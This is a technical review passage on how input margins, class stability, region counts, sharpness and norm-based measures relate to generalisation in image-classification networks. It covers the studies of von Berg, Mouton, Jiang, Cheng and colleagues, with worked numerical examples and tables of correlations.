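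## Measured margins and class stability in interpolating networks

The output margin and the Lipschitz constant L together give a lower bound on an input's distance from the decision boundary, but researchers can also estimate that distance directly. In networks that fit their training data, the average distance tends to increase with width, as does test accuracy. When networks differ in ways other than width, the average distance hardly predicts test accuracy unless researchers exclude most directions from the search for the boundary.

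### Estimating the distance to the boundary

To estimate an input margin, researchers use adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction.

The simplest estimate treats the scores as linear. If i is the predicted class, the estimated distance to the boundary with class j is

(gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x)) / ‖∇gᵢ(x) − ∇gⱼ(x)‖,

and the estimated margin is the smallest such value over all j. It is a local version of the normalised margin, with the slope at x in place of L. For example, the two-class score x² − 1 has the value 8 and the slope 6 at x = 3, so the estimate is 8/6, or 1.33. The boundary is at x = 1, so the true distance is 2. An attack called DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point. Here it moves to 1.67, then 1.13, then 1.01, and the total distance approaches 2.

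A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, because a point where the prediction has changed cannot be closer than the decision boundary. If the attack misses a nearer point, it overstates the margin. Dividing the output margin by an upper bound on L understates the input margin, and a bound ten times too large makes the ratio ten times smaller. Suppose an attack succeeds at distance 0.5, the output margin is 8 and the upper bound on L is 100. With more than two classes, the guaranteed distance is 8/(√2 × 100), so the input margin lies between about 0.06 and 0.5.

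### How class stability changes with width

Von Berg and colleagues estimated class stability, the average input margin, in networks of increasing width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks of widths 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. They used five random seeds and trained until a network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. An eight-layer network of width 128 did not reach 99% on CIFAR-10 within 400 epochs, so they left it out.

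In the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width and then levelled off, as did normalised co-stability, computed with ECLipsE's upper bound on L. Test accuracy followed the same pattern, but the weight norms did not. Attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary and normalised co-stability underestimates it, so a rise in both is better evidence that the distance grew than a rise in either alone. For the convolutional networks, only class stability is reported, and it also increased with width.

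They attacked each test image at seven maximum radii from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the shortest successful perturbation, or a distance of 2 if every attack failed. They describe the averages as conservative lower bounds. That would require every boundary point found to be the nearest one and every failure to mean that the boundary is more than 2 away, but an attack can also fail because it misses a closer boundary. The cap has a limited effect because more than 90% of attacks succeeded. If the remaining images were at distance 3, the average would rise by at most 0.1.

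On MNIST, stability also increased with width in networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. The scores of such a network have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the pattern does not seem to depend on a smooth score. The measured distances are probably less accurate for these networks, because the true gradient is zero at almost every input and a gradient-based attack has to use a smooth substitute for it.

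Von Berg and colleagues expect stability to level off as a network approaches the best possible classifier, whose stability is finite. Their fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, far from the best possible, so they apply the argument to the best classifier that such networks can represent. Class stability does not depend on the labels, so the average includes the misclassified images, which are about half of the total. For those images, a large distance means only that the wrong prediction is hard to change.

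With only four or five widths, any quantity that rises and levels off would match test accuracy about as well. The experiments also leave out the most informative part of the double descent curve, around the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks, so they cannot show whether stability is lowest there. Even the smallest four-layer network on MNIST has about 150,000 weights for 60,000 images, and every network included nearly interpolates its data.

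*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) covers more of that curve, although its networks were trained on adversarially perturbed images. It reports robust test error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either unperturbed or after an attack within a fixed radius. As residual networks became wider, this error showed double descent around a width factor of 5, well before the networks could fit their perturbed training images. It then kept falling, from 51.4% at a factor of 10 to 48.8% at 20, the widest network tried. The widest network therefore correctly classified more test images that attacks within the radius could not push across a decision boundary.

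### Training time as a confounder

In eight-layer networks on MNIST, stability at first fell as width increased. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this to training time, because the narrowest networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% accuracy and the widest only two. When they trained every network for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range. It also rose with width among much wider networks, up to width 16,384, which all needed a similar number of epochs.

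Cross-entropy training keeps increasing the output margin after a network has fitted its data, but the input margin does not necessarily increase too. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the average distance to the boundary fell during phases of training when test error was also falling significantly. Images were also very close to the boundary before the first weight update. Distances measured at different points in training are therefore hard to compare, even for the same architecture.

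### Gaussian data with different variances

The stability theorems assume isoperimetry, under which smooth functions are nearly constant on most inputs. To test the role of this assumption, von Berg and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates and labels from a linear rule. They trained networks of every width for as many epochs as the smallest network needed to reach 99% accuracy. When the variance σ² of each coordinate was small enough to keep the isoperimetry constant c = 784σ² near 1, stability rose with width and then levelled off. At higher variances, stability no longer rose steadily with width, and it fell in the widest networks.

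They suggest that weaker concentration disrupts the benefit of width, and say that confirming this would require testing more widths and more complex data. However, changing the variance is a poor test of concentration because it only rescales the inputs. Doubling the length of every input doubles all distances to the boundary and also doubles the theorem's limit on stability, which is proportional to √c. The theorem therefore allows the same relation between width and stability at every variance, apart from the units. The fall must come from something that was not rescaled, such as the initial weights, the step size or the attack radii. A fairer test would change the shape of the distribution and keep its scale fixed.

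### Input margins as predictors of test accuracy

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, compared networks that differ in more than width. They used 550 image classifiers from the 2020 Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition, which divides them into eight groups. The networks in each group were trained on the same data set but vary in architecture and training settings. All reached nearly zero training loss, so ranking them by test accuracy is essentially the same as ranking them by generalisation gap.

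Each network's margin is its average input margin over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. Kendall's rank correlation compares the ranking of networks by margin with their ranking by test accuracy. It is the fraction of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.24 means that 62% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

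| Data set | One linear step | DeepFool | DeepFool in main directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
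| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Input margins measured in the ordinary way predict generalisation poorly, and in some groups of networks, those with larger margins tend to generalise worse. The more accurate search for the margin lowers the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.09, so measurement error does not explain the poor predictions. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also concludes that input margins are not a reliable measure, and notes that errors in the linear estimate can change the ranking of models.

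The last column shows the results when the search is limited to the principal components of the training images, the directions in which those images vary most. Mouton and colleagues used between three and eight components, choosing the number for each data set by looking for a bend in the plot of variance. The average correlation rose to 0.66, which means that 83% of pairs were in the right order. They developed the method on the first four groups in the table, so the last four are a fairer test. In those four, the average correlation was 0.68 for the restricted margin and 0.06 for the ordinary margin calculated from one linear step.

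The restricted margin still has weaknesses. In the first CIFAR-10 group, networks with two convolutional layers followed a different relationship between margin and accuracy from those with six, so the same margin can correspond to different accuracies at different depths. In the group trained on CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, the highest correlation was only about 0.4, and it required 270 components.

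### Which directions should count

Mouton and colleagues use the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image, to illustrate the problem. Suppose a classifier's score is x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ separates the classes and x₂ is a border pixel that is always 0. An image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 is 1/√10, or about 0.32, from the boundary. Without the border pixel's weight, the distance would be 1. The classifiers with and without the weight agree on every image that can occur, so they have the same test error, but class stability is about three times as high without it.

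If a pixel is 0 in every training image, the loss has no gradient with respect to the first-layer weights attached to it, so they keep their random initial values unless a penalty shrinks them. The input margin is the shortest distance to the decision boundary in any direction, so irrelevant directions, such as changes to that pixel, can lower it but never raise it. A margin used to predict test error should exclude these directions, but they matter for security because an attacker can change any pixel.

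The theorem of von Berg and colleagues concerns distances within a chosen input space, which could in principle contain only realistic images. Their attacks can also use unrealistic images, so the measured distances may depend partly on directions that do not affect test accuracy.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) had already proposed measuring distances along chosen sets of directions. Mouton and colleagues tried successive blocks of ten principal components and found that later blocks predicted accuracy less well. In the first CIFAR-10 group, the correlation became negative. The decision boundary was also much closer along the later components, particularly between about the 100th and the 1,000th.

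Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurements, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, and also found the boundary close by in many directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on adversarially perturbed images. The table gives the number of images whose prediction did not change under a perturbation of each length, calculated from their accuracy figures.

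| Length | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |

A perturbation of length 0.5 changed every prediction of the ordinary network, even in the tenth direction, but this network had the higher test accuracy, 95.3% against 90.8%. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected boundary distances far more than architecture or test accuracy did. Class stability can therefore follow test accuracy as networks of one kind get wider, but wrongly rank two networks trained by different methods.

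### Counting decision regions

Another way to study the boundary is to count the separate regions it creates. Somepalli et al. (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, examined planes through the input space and found that networks near the interpolation threshold split these planes into many small regions, while very narrow and very wide networks produced relatively few.

In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) repeated this with four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They drew planes through 500 sets of three training images from the same class, and classified 2,500 points on each plane. As width increased, the average number of regions rose and fell with test error. The peak was higher when they gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. The size of the weights did not explain it. These experiments include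 networks on both sides of the threshold, so they show the double descent curve that the class-stability experiments lack.

A simpler method counts regions along the straight line between two random training images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Within each of three architectures, the average count had a correlation of 0.98 with the generalisation gap. For nine architectures on ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. The output margin correlated poorly with the gap, but they did not divide it by any measure of steepness, so this result is only weak evidence about the normalised margin.

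The counts vary little. About 90% of random pairs of CIFAR-10 images belong to different classes, and the line between such a pair crosses at least two regions in an interpolating network, so the average cannot be below about 1.9. ResNet-18 averaged about 3.3 at the end of training. An untrained network averaged 1.13 because it gives nearly every input the same label. Between epochs 40 and 200, the average count rose from 3.02 to 3.26, while the average gap grew from 7 to 32 percentage points. The correlation between count and gap across settings was −0.53 at epoch 20 and reached 0.98 only at epoch 100. Region counts therefore seem useful for comparing fully trained networks, but not for following one network through training.

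The correlation of 0.98 may also depend on the choice of settings. Larger learning rates reduced both the region count and the gap, and a single strong influence can produce a high correlation. On the competition's more varied networks, Mouton and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.45 in the development groups and 0.54 in the test groups, but −0.23 in the first CIFAR-10 group. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than the ordinary correlation coefficient for the same data, but that would not explain a negative value. Measuring the area of regions whose class matched none of the three images worked better than counting regions, with an average of 0.66 in the test groups, close to the restricted margin's 0.68.

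### Whether training favours large input margins

Von Berg and colleagues treat a small number of regions as a proxy for a large input margin, but the number of regions does not determine the margin. A single boundary may pass very close to every training point, while a chessboard has many regions and the centre of each square is still far from any edge. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) shows a case in which ordinary networks learn much simpler boundaries than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, but have smaller margins.

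Li and colleagues prove that large steps in gradient descent limit the number of regions in a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error. Without biases, each hidden unit switches on or off at most once along a straight line, so the number of units active at the two ends limits how often the score can change sign. Active units also add curvature to the loss. Li and colleagues assume that training keeps the largest curvature near 2/η, where η is the step size, so for n training inputs of length at least r, the average number of regions is at most of order n/(r²η). With n = 50,000, r = 30 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 2,200 regions, compared with about three in their much deeper trained networks. The theorem gives a reason why larger steps lead to fewer regions, but it doesn't account for the size of the effect.

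In theory, maximising the output margin can make a network less stable. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks, where gradient descent tends to maximise the output margin relative to the size of the weights. Suppose there are d perpendicular training inputs of length √d, with one hidden unit for each. With suitable negative biases, each unit can respond only near its own input, and then no perturbation shorter than √d/2 reverses a prediction. Another network fits the same data with smaller weights and no biases, so margin maximisation favours it. In that network, every training input lies exactly at the threshold of all the other units. If half the inputs belong to each class, a perturbation of length √2 towards all the inputs of the opposite class reduces the score to zero. For d = 784, that distance is about 1.4, compared with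 at least 14 for the network with biases. A preference for small weights therefore cannot by itself explain why wider networks were more stable.

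## Comparisons across many trained networks

Most experiments described so far changed one thing at a time, usually network width. Jiang and colleagues warn that such experiments can mislead, because width may change both a measure and the generalisation gap even if the measure has no effect on the gap. A harder test is to train many networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, compute a measure for each from its weights and training data, and check whether the measure ranks the networks in order of their generalisation gaps. Output margins and spectral norms do much worse on this test than in the width experiments.

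### Scoring a measure by its rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the fraction of pairs of networks in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, minus the fraction in which it has the smaller gap.

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Gap (percentage points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Low | 20 | 3 |
| B | 2 | High | 16 | 4 |
| C | 4 | Low | 12 | 1 |
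| D | 4 | High | 8 | 2 |

The measure ranks A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D correctly, because the shallow networks have larger values and larger gaps. It ranks A–B and C–D wrongly, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

Jiang and colleagues also use a granulated form, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. The pairs that differ only in depth are A–C and B–D, and the measure ranks both correctly, for a score of 1. The pairs that differ only in learning rate are A–B and C–D, and it ranks both incorrectly, for a score of −1. Ψ is the average of these scores, 0. In their experiments, a measure that identified depth perfectly and otherwise guessed would have τ = 0.362 but Ψ of only 0.11.

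The third score, conditional mutual information, compares networks in pairs. It is how much knowing which network has the larger measure reveals about which has the larger generalisation gap, given that up to two of the networks' settings are already known. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores direction, so a measure that always ranks the two networks in the wrong order scores as high as one that always ranks them correctly.

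### From Jacobian norms to more than 40 measures

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) compared thousands of networks and found that those with smaller Jacobian norms near the training data tended to generalise better. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) estimated how far training points lie from the decision boundary at the input and at several hidden layers. It then fitted a regression to predict the generalisation gap from a few summary statistics of these distances.

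The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues responded partly to weaknesses in this earlier work. Novak and colleagues had looked only at correlations for a few measures. The 2018 margin study had not varied depth, its networks had very different training errors, and its regression coefficients had to be fitted to the networks.

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" (Jiang et al., 2020) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination of three values of seven hyperparameters, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Training stopped when cross-entropy reached 0.01, and almost all the networks had at least 99% training accuracy. Five repetitions and another run on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

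The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for some of the measures. A positive score means that larger values of a measure go with larger generalisation gaps, as the theory behind each measure predicts. The last column gives the lowest of the seven scores that make up Ψ.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | Lowest score for one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / output margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.59 (dropout) |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 (depth) |
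| Product of spectral norms / margin | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.91 (depth) |
| Full spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 (depth) |
| Input gradient norm | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.05 (learning rate) |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.05 (learning rate) |
| Sharpness combined with weight norm | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.36 (dropout) |
| Sharpness alone | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.33 (dropout) |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 (dropout) |
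| True gap plus random noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.36 (width) |

The last row, included for comparison, ranks the networks by their true gaps plus noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This ranking has a Ψ of only 0.49, because networks that differ in one setting often have almost the same gap. The path norm is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the squared weights along each path.

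The product of spectral norms divided by the margin is the measure closest to the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and it ranks 78% of pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks had larger products but smaller generalisation gaps. The measure also does poorly on the other six settings, where its average score is −0.38. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the gap but increased the norms. When Jiang and colleagues adjusted the measure for the number of layers, the score for depth changed from negative to 0.91. The adjustment could not change the other six scores, so Ψ, the average over all seven settings, was still negative at −0.20.

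The product carries information about the generalisation gap. When the product is divided by the margin, its conditional mutual information with the gap is 0.048, compared with 0.054 for relative sharpness and 0.005 for the margin alone. A practitioner could use it to choose among networks like these, but would have to prefer those with the worse bound, because they tend to have the smaller gap.

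### Whether the margin correlated consistently

Von Berg and colleagues cite the study by Jiang and colleagues as evidence that the margin was "one of the few quantities that consistently correlated with generalization", and describe the margin as the distance to the decision boundary. Jiang and colleagues measured the output margin rather than this distance, taking the 10th percentile over the training set. They noted that the margin alone is not a sensible measure because it depends on scale.

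Their results are not consistent across settings either. The appendix also lists nearly the same scores for 1/margin as the main text, but with every sign reversed. The scores for the product of spectral norms help resolve this discrepancy. If 1/margin is positively correlated with the gap when a setting changes, dividing the product by the margin should raise the product's score for that setting.

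| Setting changed | 1/margin (main text) | Product | Product / margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.312 | −0.464 | −0.308 |
| Dropout | −0.593 | −0.724 | −0.782 |
| Learning rate | 0.234 | −0.722 | −0.702 |
| Depth | 0.758 | −0.909 | −0.907 |
| Optimiser | 0.223 | −0.197 | −0.166 |
| Weight decay | −0.211 | −0.142 | −0.148 |
| Width | 0.125 | −0.218 | −0.179 |

Dividing by the margin raises the score in the five settings where the main text gives a positive sign and lowers it in the other two. So the main text is probably right, and the appendix probably lists scores for the margin itself.

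With these signs, networks with larger margins tended to have smaller gaps, but the margin ranks only 56% of pairs correctly. Most of its Ψ comes from depth, and the average over the other six settings is just 0.015. On SVHN, the median margin reaches τ = 0.38 in the expected direction, but this is again due to depth, and the average over the other six settings is −0.09. The study therefore shows that deeper networks had larger output margins and smaller gaps, but it does not show that the margin consistently predicts generalisation.

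To save time, Jiang and colleagues estimated the cross-entropy training loss from 100 random batches, so the networks stopped training at slightly different losses. These accidental differences predicted the generalisation gap a little better than the margin did, with a Ψ of 0.147 against 0.121. Because cross-entropy and the output margin are closely related, the differences in loss may also account for part of the margin's modest overall score.

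### How the stopping rule affects the scores

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network at a fixed loss because a fixed number of steps would let some networks fit their data more closely than others. Training loss alone could then predict the generalisation gap.

Fixing the loss also limits how much the output margin can vary. With two classes and a margin of m at every training point, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which equals 0.01 when m is 4.6. In real networks the margin varies across training points, but networks with the same average loss cannot have very different typical margins. The margin therefore scored poorly partly because of the experiment's design. This limited variation also helps to explain why dividing the spectral product by the margin made so little difference. If the products vary much more than the margins do, they almost entirely determine the ranking.

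When margins are nearly equal, the normalised margin depends mostly on steepness. The measure closest to the Jacobian norm is the input gradient norm, which has a positive score for all seven settings and ranks 69% of pairs correctly. This is the study's best support for the margin explanation, and it agrees with the findings of Novak and colleagues. The support is limited because Jiang and colleagues list the measure without a formula, so it may be the gradient of the loss rather than of the scores, and because its score for learning rate on SVHN is −0.23.

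The results also depend on the loss at which training stops. Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with networks stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Ψ fell from 0.34 to 0.15 for the input gradient norm and from 0.51 to 0.26 for relative sharpness. It was almost exactly zero for the median margin and still strongly negative, at −0.36, for the product of spectral norms.

Networks stopped at the same training loss have trained for different numbers of steps, and those that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps (τ = −0.26). A stopping rule can equalise the number of steps or the training loss, but generally not both, and the choice affects any quantity that grows during training, including the Lipschitz constant L.

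### Worst cases and the 2020 competition

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure can do well on average and still fail badly in some experimental environments. It asks for measures that rank networks correctly in every environment, and none of those it tested did. The lowest scores in the table of measures above are a much weaker version of this test, because each still averages over hundreds of small groups of networks. The margin and the spectral measures fail even this version. Relative sharpness passes it, and the input gradient norm and the path norm pass narrowly.

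Mouton and colleagues took their networks from a competition at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference. Entrants submitted measures that turn a network and its data set into a single number, and the organisers scored each measure by conditional mutual information. The runner-up, described in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021), tests how a network responds to altered training images.

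The alterations include flipping, cropping and brightening an image, and erasing part of it. If the predicted class stays the same, the penalty is the change in its probability. If the class changes, the penalty is a fixed number, which is larger for alterations that preserve the image's texture. The best submission used a penalty of 6 for a flip and 12 for a flip with increased colour saturation. Networks with a lower total penalty should generalise better.

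This submission scored 41.8 on the public networks, which were trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 10.6 on the private ones. Aithal and colleagues chose the penalties by experiment, so part of the public score probably reflects tuning. From their first listed submission to their second, the public score rose from 33.7 to 40.9, while the private score rose only from 9.16 to 9.25.

The measure resembles class stability restricted to changes that real photographs might undergo. Its success is consistent with Mouton and colleagues' finding that input margins predict test accuracy much better when measured along the main directions of variation in the data.

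### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

All of these measures reduce a network to one number. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) argues that this may be why combined measures have been disappointing. In the 2019 study, combining sharpness with the weight norm gave a Ψ of 0.398, and leaving out the norm gave 0.406. Cheng and colleagues ask whether the norm adds no information or the formula loses it.

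They pair each of four measures of sharpness with each of four measures of complexity, giving sixteen pairs. The sharpness measures describe how the training loss curves when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. Two of them, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian, concern infinitesimal changes. The other two measure the rise in loss after larger changes. For the large-scale version of the trace, they add random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation equal to a fixed fraction of that weight's size (one half in the main experiments), and divide the average rise in loss by the square of that fraction.

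The complexity measures are the length of the weight vector, the path norm, the product of spectral norms (the product bound) and the function norm. The function norm is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit.

Cheng and colleagues compare two networks only when one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, rather than combining the two factors. Such a pair is contradictory if the network with the lower values has the larger generalisation gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the fraction of these candidate pairs that are contradictory.

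The four networks from the earlier example show how the count works. Suppose the measure is sharpness, and A, B, C and D have sharpness 3, 4, 1 and 2 and complexity 2, 4, 3 and 1, respectively.

| Pair | Lower sharpness | Lower complexity | Smaller gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | A | B | Contradictory |
| A–C | C | A | C | Not a candidate |
| A–D | D | D | D | Correct |
| B–C | C | C | C | Correct |
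| B–D | D | D | D | Correct |
| C–D | C | D | D | Not a candidate |

One of the four candidate pairs is contradictory, so the rate is 25%. Guessing would give about 50%.

Cheng and colleagues also fit a linear regression,

gap = β₀ + β_S × sharpness + β_C × complexity + error,

and report R², the share of the variation in the gap that it explains. Both coefficients should be positive if lower sharpness and lower complexity are good for generalisation.

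They trained at least 48 networks in each of twelve settings, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. This left 24 to 58 per setting. The table gives results for the large-scale trace, paired first with the function norm and then with the product bound. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and AdamW is a variant of Adam with weight decay.

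| Setting | Function norm: contradictions | R² | Product bound: contradictions | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 1.5% | 0.95 | 14.0% | 0.88 |
| VGG13, SGD | 2.8% | 0.97 | 21.0% | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 without normalisation, SGD | 1.5% | 0.85 | 4.4% | 0.66 |
| VGG13 without normalisation, SGD | 3.4% | 0.85 | 3.4% | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 3.6% | 0.70 | 12.7% | 0.69 |
| VGG13, AdamW | 6.7% | 0.91 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
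| ResNet18 without normalisation, AdamW | 6.0% | 0.75 | 9.7% | 0.49 |
| VGG13 without normalisation, AdamW | 6.0% | 0.78 | 4.7% | 0.83 |
| WideResNet, SGD | 1.7% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 0.90 |
| WideResNet without normalisation, SGD | 31.3% | 0.32 | 38.5% | 0.01 |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 9.4% | 0.82 | – | – |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, AdamW | 12.8% | 0.74 | – | – |

The ResNet18 and VGG13 networks classify CIFAR-10, and the others classify CIFAR-100. Pairing sharpness with the function norm works well in every setting except the WideResNet without normalisation, where none of the sixteen pairs had a rate below 27%. It also works when networks from different settings are pooled. Across the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained with SGD, the rate is 2.1% when sharpness is paired with the function norm and 28.2% when it is paired with the product bound.

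The size of the weight changes matters much more than the choice between trace and eigenvalue. For ResNet18 without normalisation, trained with SGD, pairing the infinitesimal trace with the weight norm gives a contradiction rate of 49.5%. The large-scale trace reduces this to 3.4%.

### How much the pairing adds

A low contradiction rate is easier to achieve than a low error rate over all pairs, because the test skips every pair on which the two factors disagree. For ResNet18 trained with SGD, the large-scale trace alone ranks 13.3% of pairs wrongly, and the function norm alone 25.7%. If b is the fraction of pairs that both rank wrongly, the candidates, which are the pairs on which they agree, make up 1 − 0.133 − 0.257 + 2b of all pairs. The contradiction rate of 1.5% is b divided by this fraction. So b is about 0.9%, and 63% of pairs are candidates, while the test skips the other 37%.

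The two factors together rank about 62% of all pairs correctly and 1% wrongly, and leave 37% undecided. In the same setting, the path norm alone ranks every pair, about 92% of them correctly. Combining the two factors still adds something, because they rarely err on the same networks. If their errors were independent, the contradiction rate would be higher, at about 5%.

The product bound adds nothing in some settings. For ResNet18, VGG13 and WideResNet with normalisation, all trained with SGD, the large-scale trace alone has error rates of 13.3%, 21.2% and 5.8%. Pairing it with the product bound gives contradiction rates of 14.0%, 21.0% and 5.8%, the same as pairing it with a coin toss would. The product bound's regression coefficient is also negative in five of the ten settings that have such a bound.

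Without normalisation, the result is different. In ResNet18 trained with SGD, the product bound alone ranks 46% of pairs wrongly, which is close to guessing. But when it agrees with the large-scale trace, as it does for about 38% of pairs, only 4.4% of the rankings are wrong, compared with 19.1% for the trace alone over all pairs. A measure that is little better than guessing on its own can therefore help identify when another measure is reliable.

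The contradiction rate alone cannot support Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that forcing two factors into one formula loses information. Any formula that increases with both factors ranks every candidate pair the same way, so it makes the same mistakes. It can do worse only on the remaining pairs, where it has to weigh one factor against the other. The regressions are better evidence because they fit those weights separately in each setting. When Cheng and colleagues pooled 309 networks trained with two optimisers, the large-scale trace and the function norm still had a contradiction rate of only 6.6%, but R² fell to 0.32, so a single linear formula evidently does not suit all of these networks.

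### Output scale and the gap in loss

Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by the gap in error, whereas Cheng and colleagues used the gap in cross-entropy loss. Both the gap in loss and the function norm depend on the scale of the output.

Suppose that a two-class network classifies every training point correctly with an output margin of m, and misclassifies 10% of test points by the same margin. A correct prediction has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)), and a wrong one has a loss that is higher by m. The gap between test and training loss is therefore 0.1 × m, which is 0.5 for m = 5 and 1.0 for m = 10. Doubling the scores doubles both this gap and the function norm without changing any predicted class. The networks with m = 5 and m = 10 would both pass the filter, since their training losses are 0.007 and 0.00005. The function norm could therefore predict the gap in loss well even among networks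 that make the same errors.

The scale of a network's scores may also help to explain why sharpness predicts generalisation better when it is measured with large weight changes than with small ones. Scaling up the scores of a confident network flattens the loss close to its minimum, so infinitesimal sharpness falls. But large random weight changes can alter many predictions, and each mistake adds more to the loss when the scores are larger. Sharpness measured this way can therefore rise with scale, as the gap in loss does. In the four CIFAR-10 settings with SGD, the infinitesimal trace alone ranked 55% to 63% of pairs wrongly, which is worse than guessing, while the large-scale trace ranked 13% to 21% wrongly. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error would show how much of this difference is due to scale.

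Such an effect is possible because the filter sets only a maximum loss. Networks that keep training after fitting their data can have much larger scores and much lower losses than networks that barely pass the filter. The 2019 study, by contrast, stopped every network at about the same loss.

### Whether the margin and the Lipschitz constant should stay separate

Cheng and colleagues did not test the margin, so their results do not show whether dividing it by L also loses information. There is good reason to expect a difference, because dividing the margin by L removes the scale of the scores, and that scale does not affect classification error. The formulas that combine sharpness with a norm, by contrast, weight the two factors in a way that a different derivation could change.

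If margin and Lipschitz constant were compared separately rather than as a ratio, the contradiction rate would depend on the arbitrary scale of each network's scores. For example, one network has a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, and another has a margin of 30 and a constant of 60, so their ratios are 1 and 0.5. A Pareto comparison can't rank them, because the first network has the smaller constant but the second has the larger margin. Dividing the second network's scores by 12 changes none of its predictions, but it reduces the margin to 2.5 and the constant to 5. The first network is now better on both counts, so the two form a candidate pair.

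This argument requires the true L. The product bound can exceed L by very different factors in different networks, and dividing by the margin does not correct that, so a fitted combination of the margin and the bound might predict better than their ratio. One way to check would be to regress the logarithm of the gap in error on the logarithms of the margin and of the estimate of L. If only the ratio matters, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Coefficients of different sizes would suggest that the scale of the scores is related to how the networks were trained, or that the errors in the estimate vary systematically between networks.

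## Experiments that force the Lipschitz constant or the margin to change

Comparisons across trained networks cannot show that a small Lipschitz constant L causes good predictions. Networks that learn the true pattern in their data may end up smoother as a result, or a third factor such as width may affect both smoothness and test error. An experiment that changes L or the margin directly and then measures test error can help separate these explanations. Luo and colleagues group the available methods by what they restrict: the weights, the gradients, the activations or the margins between classes.

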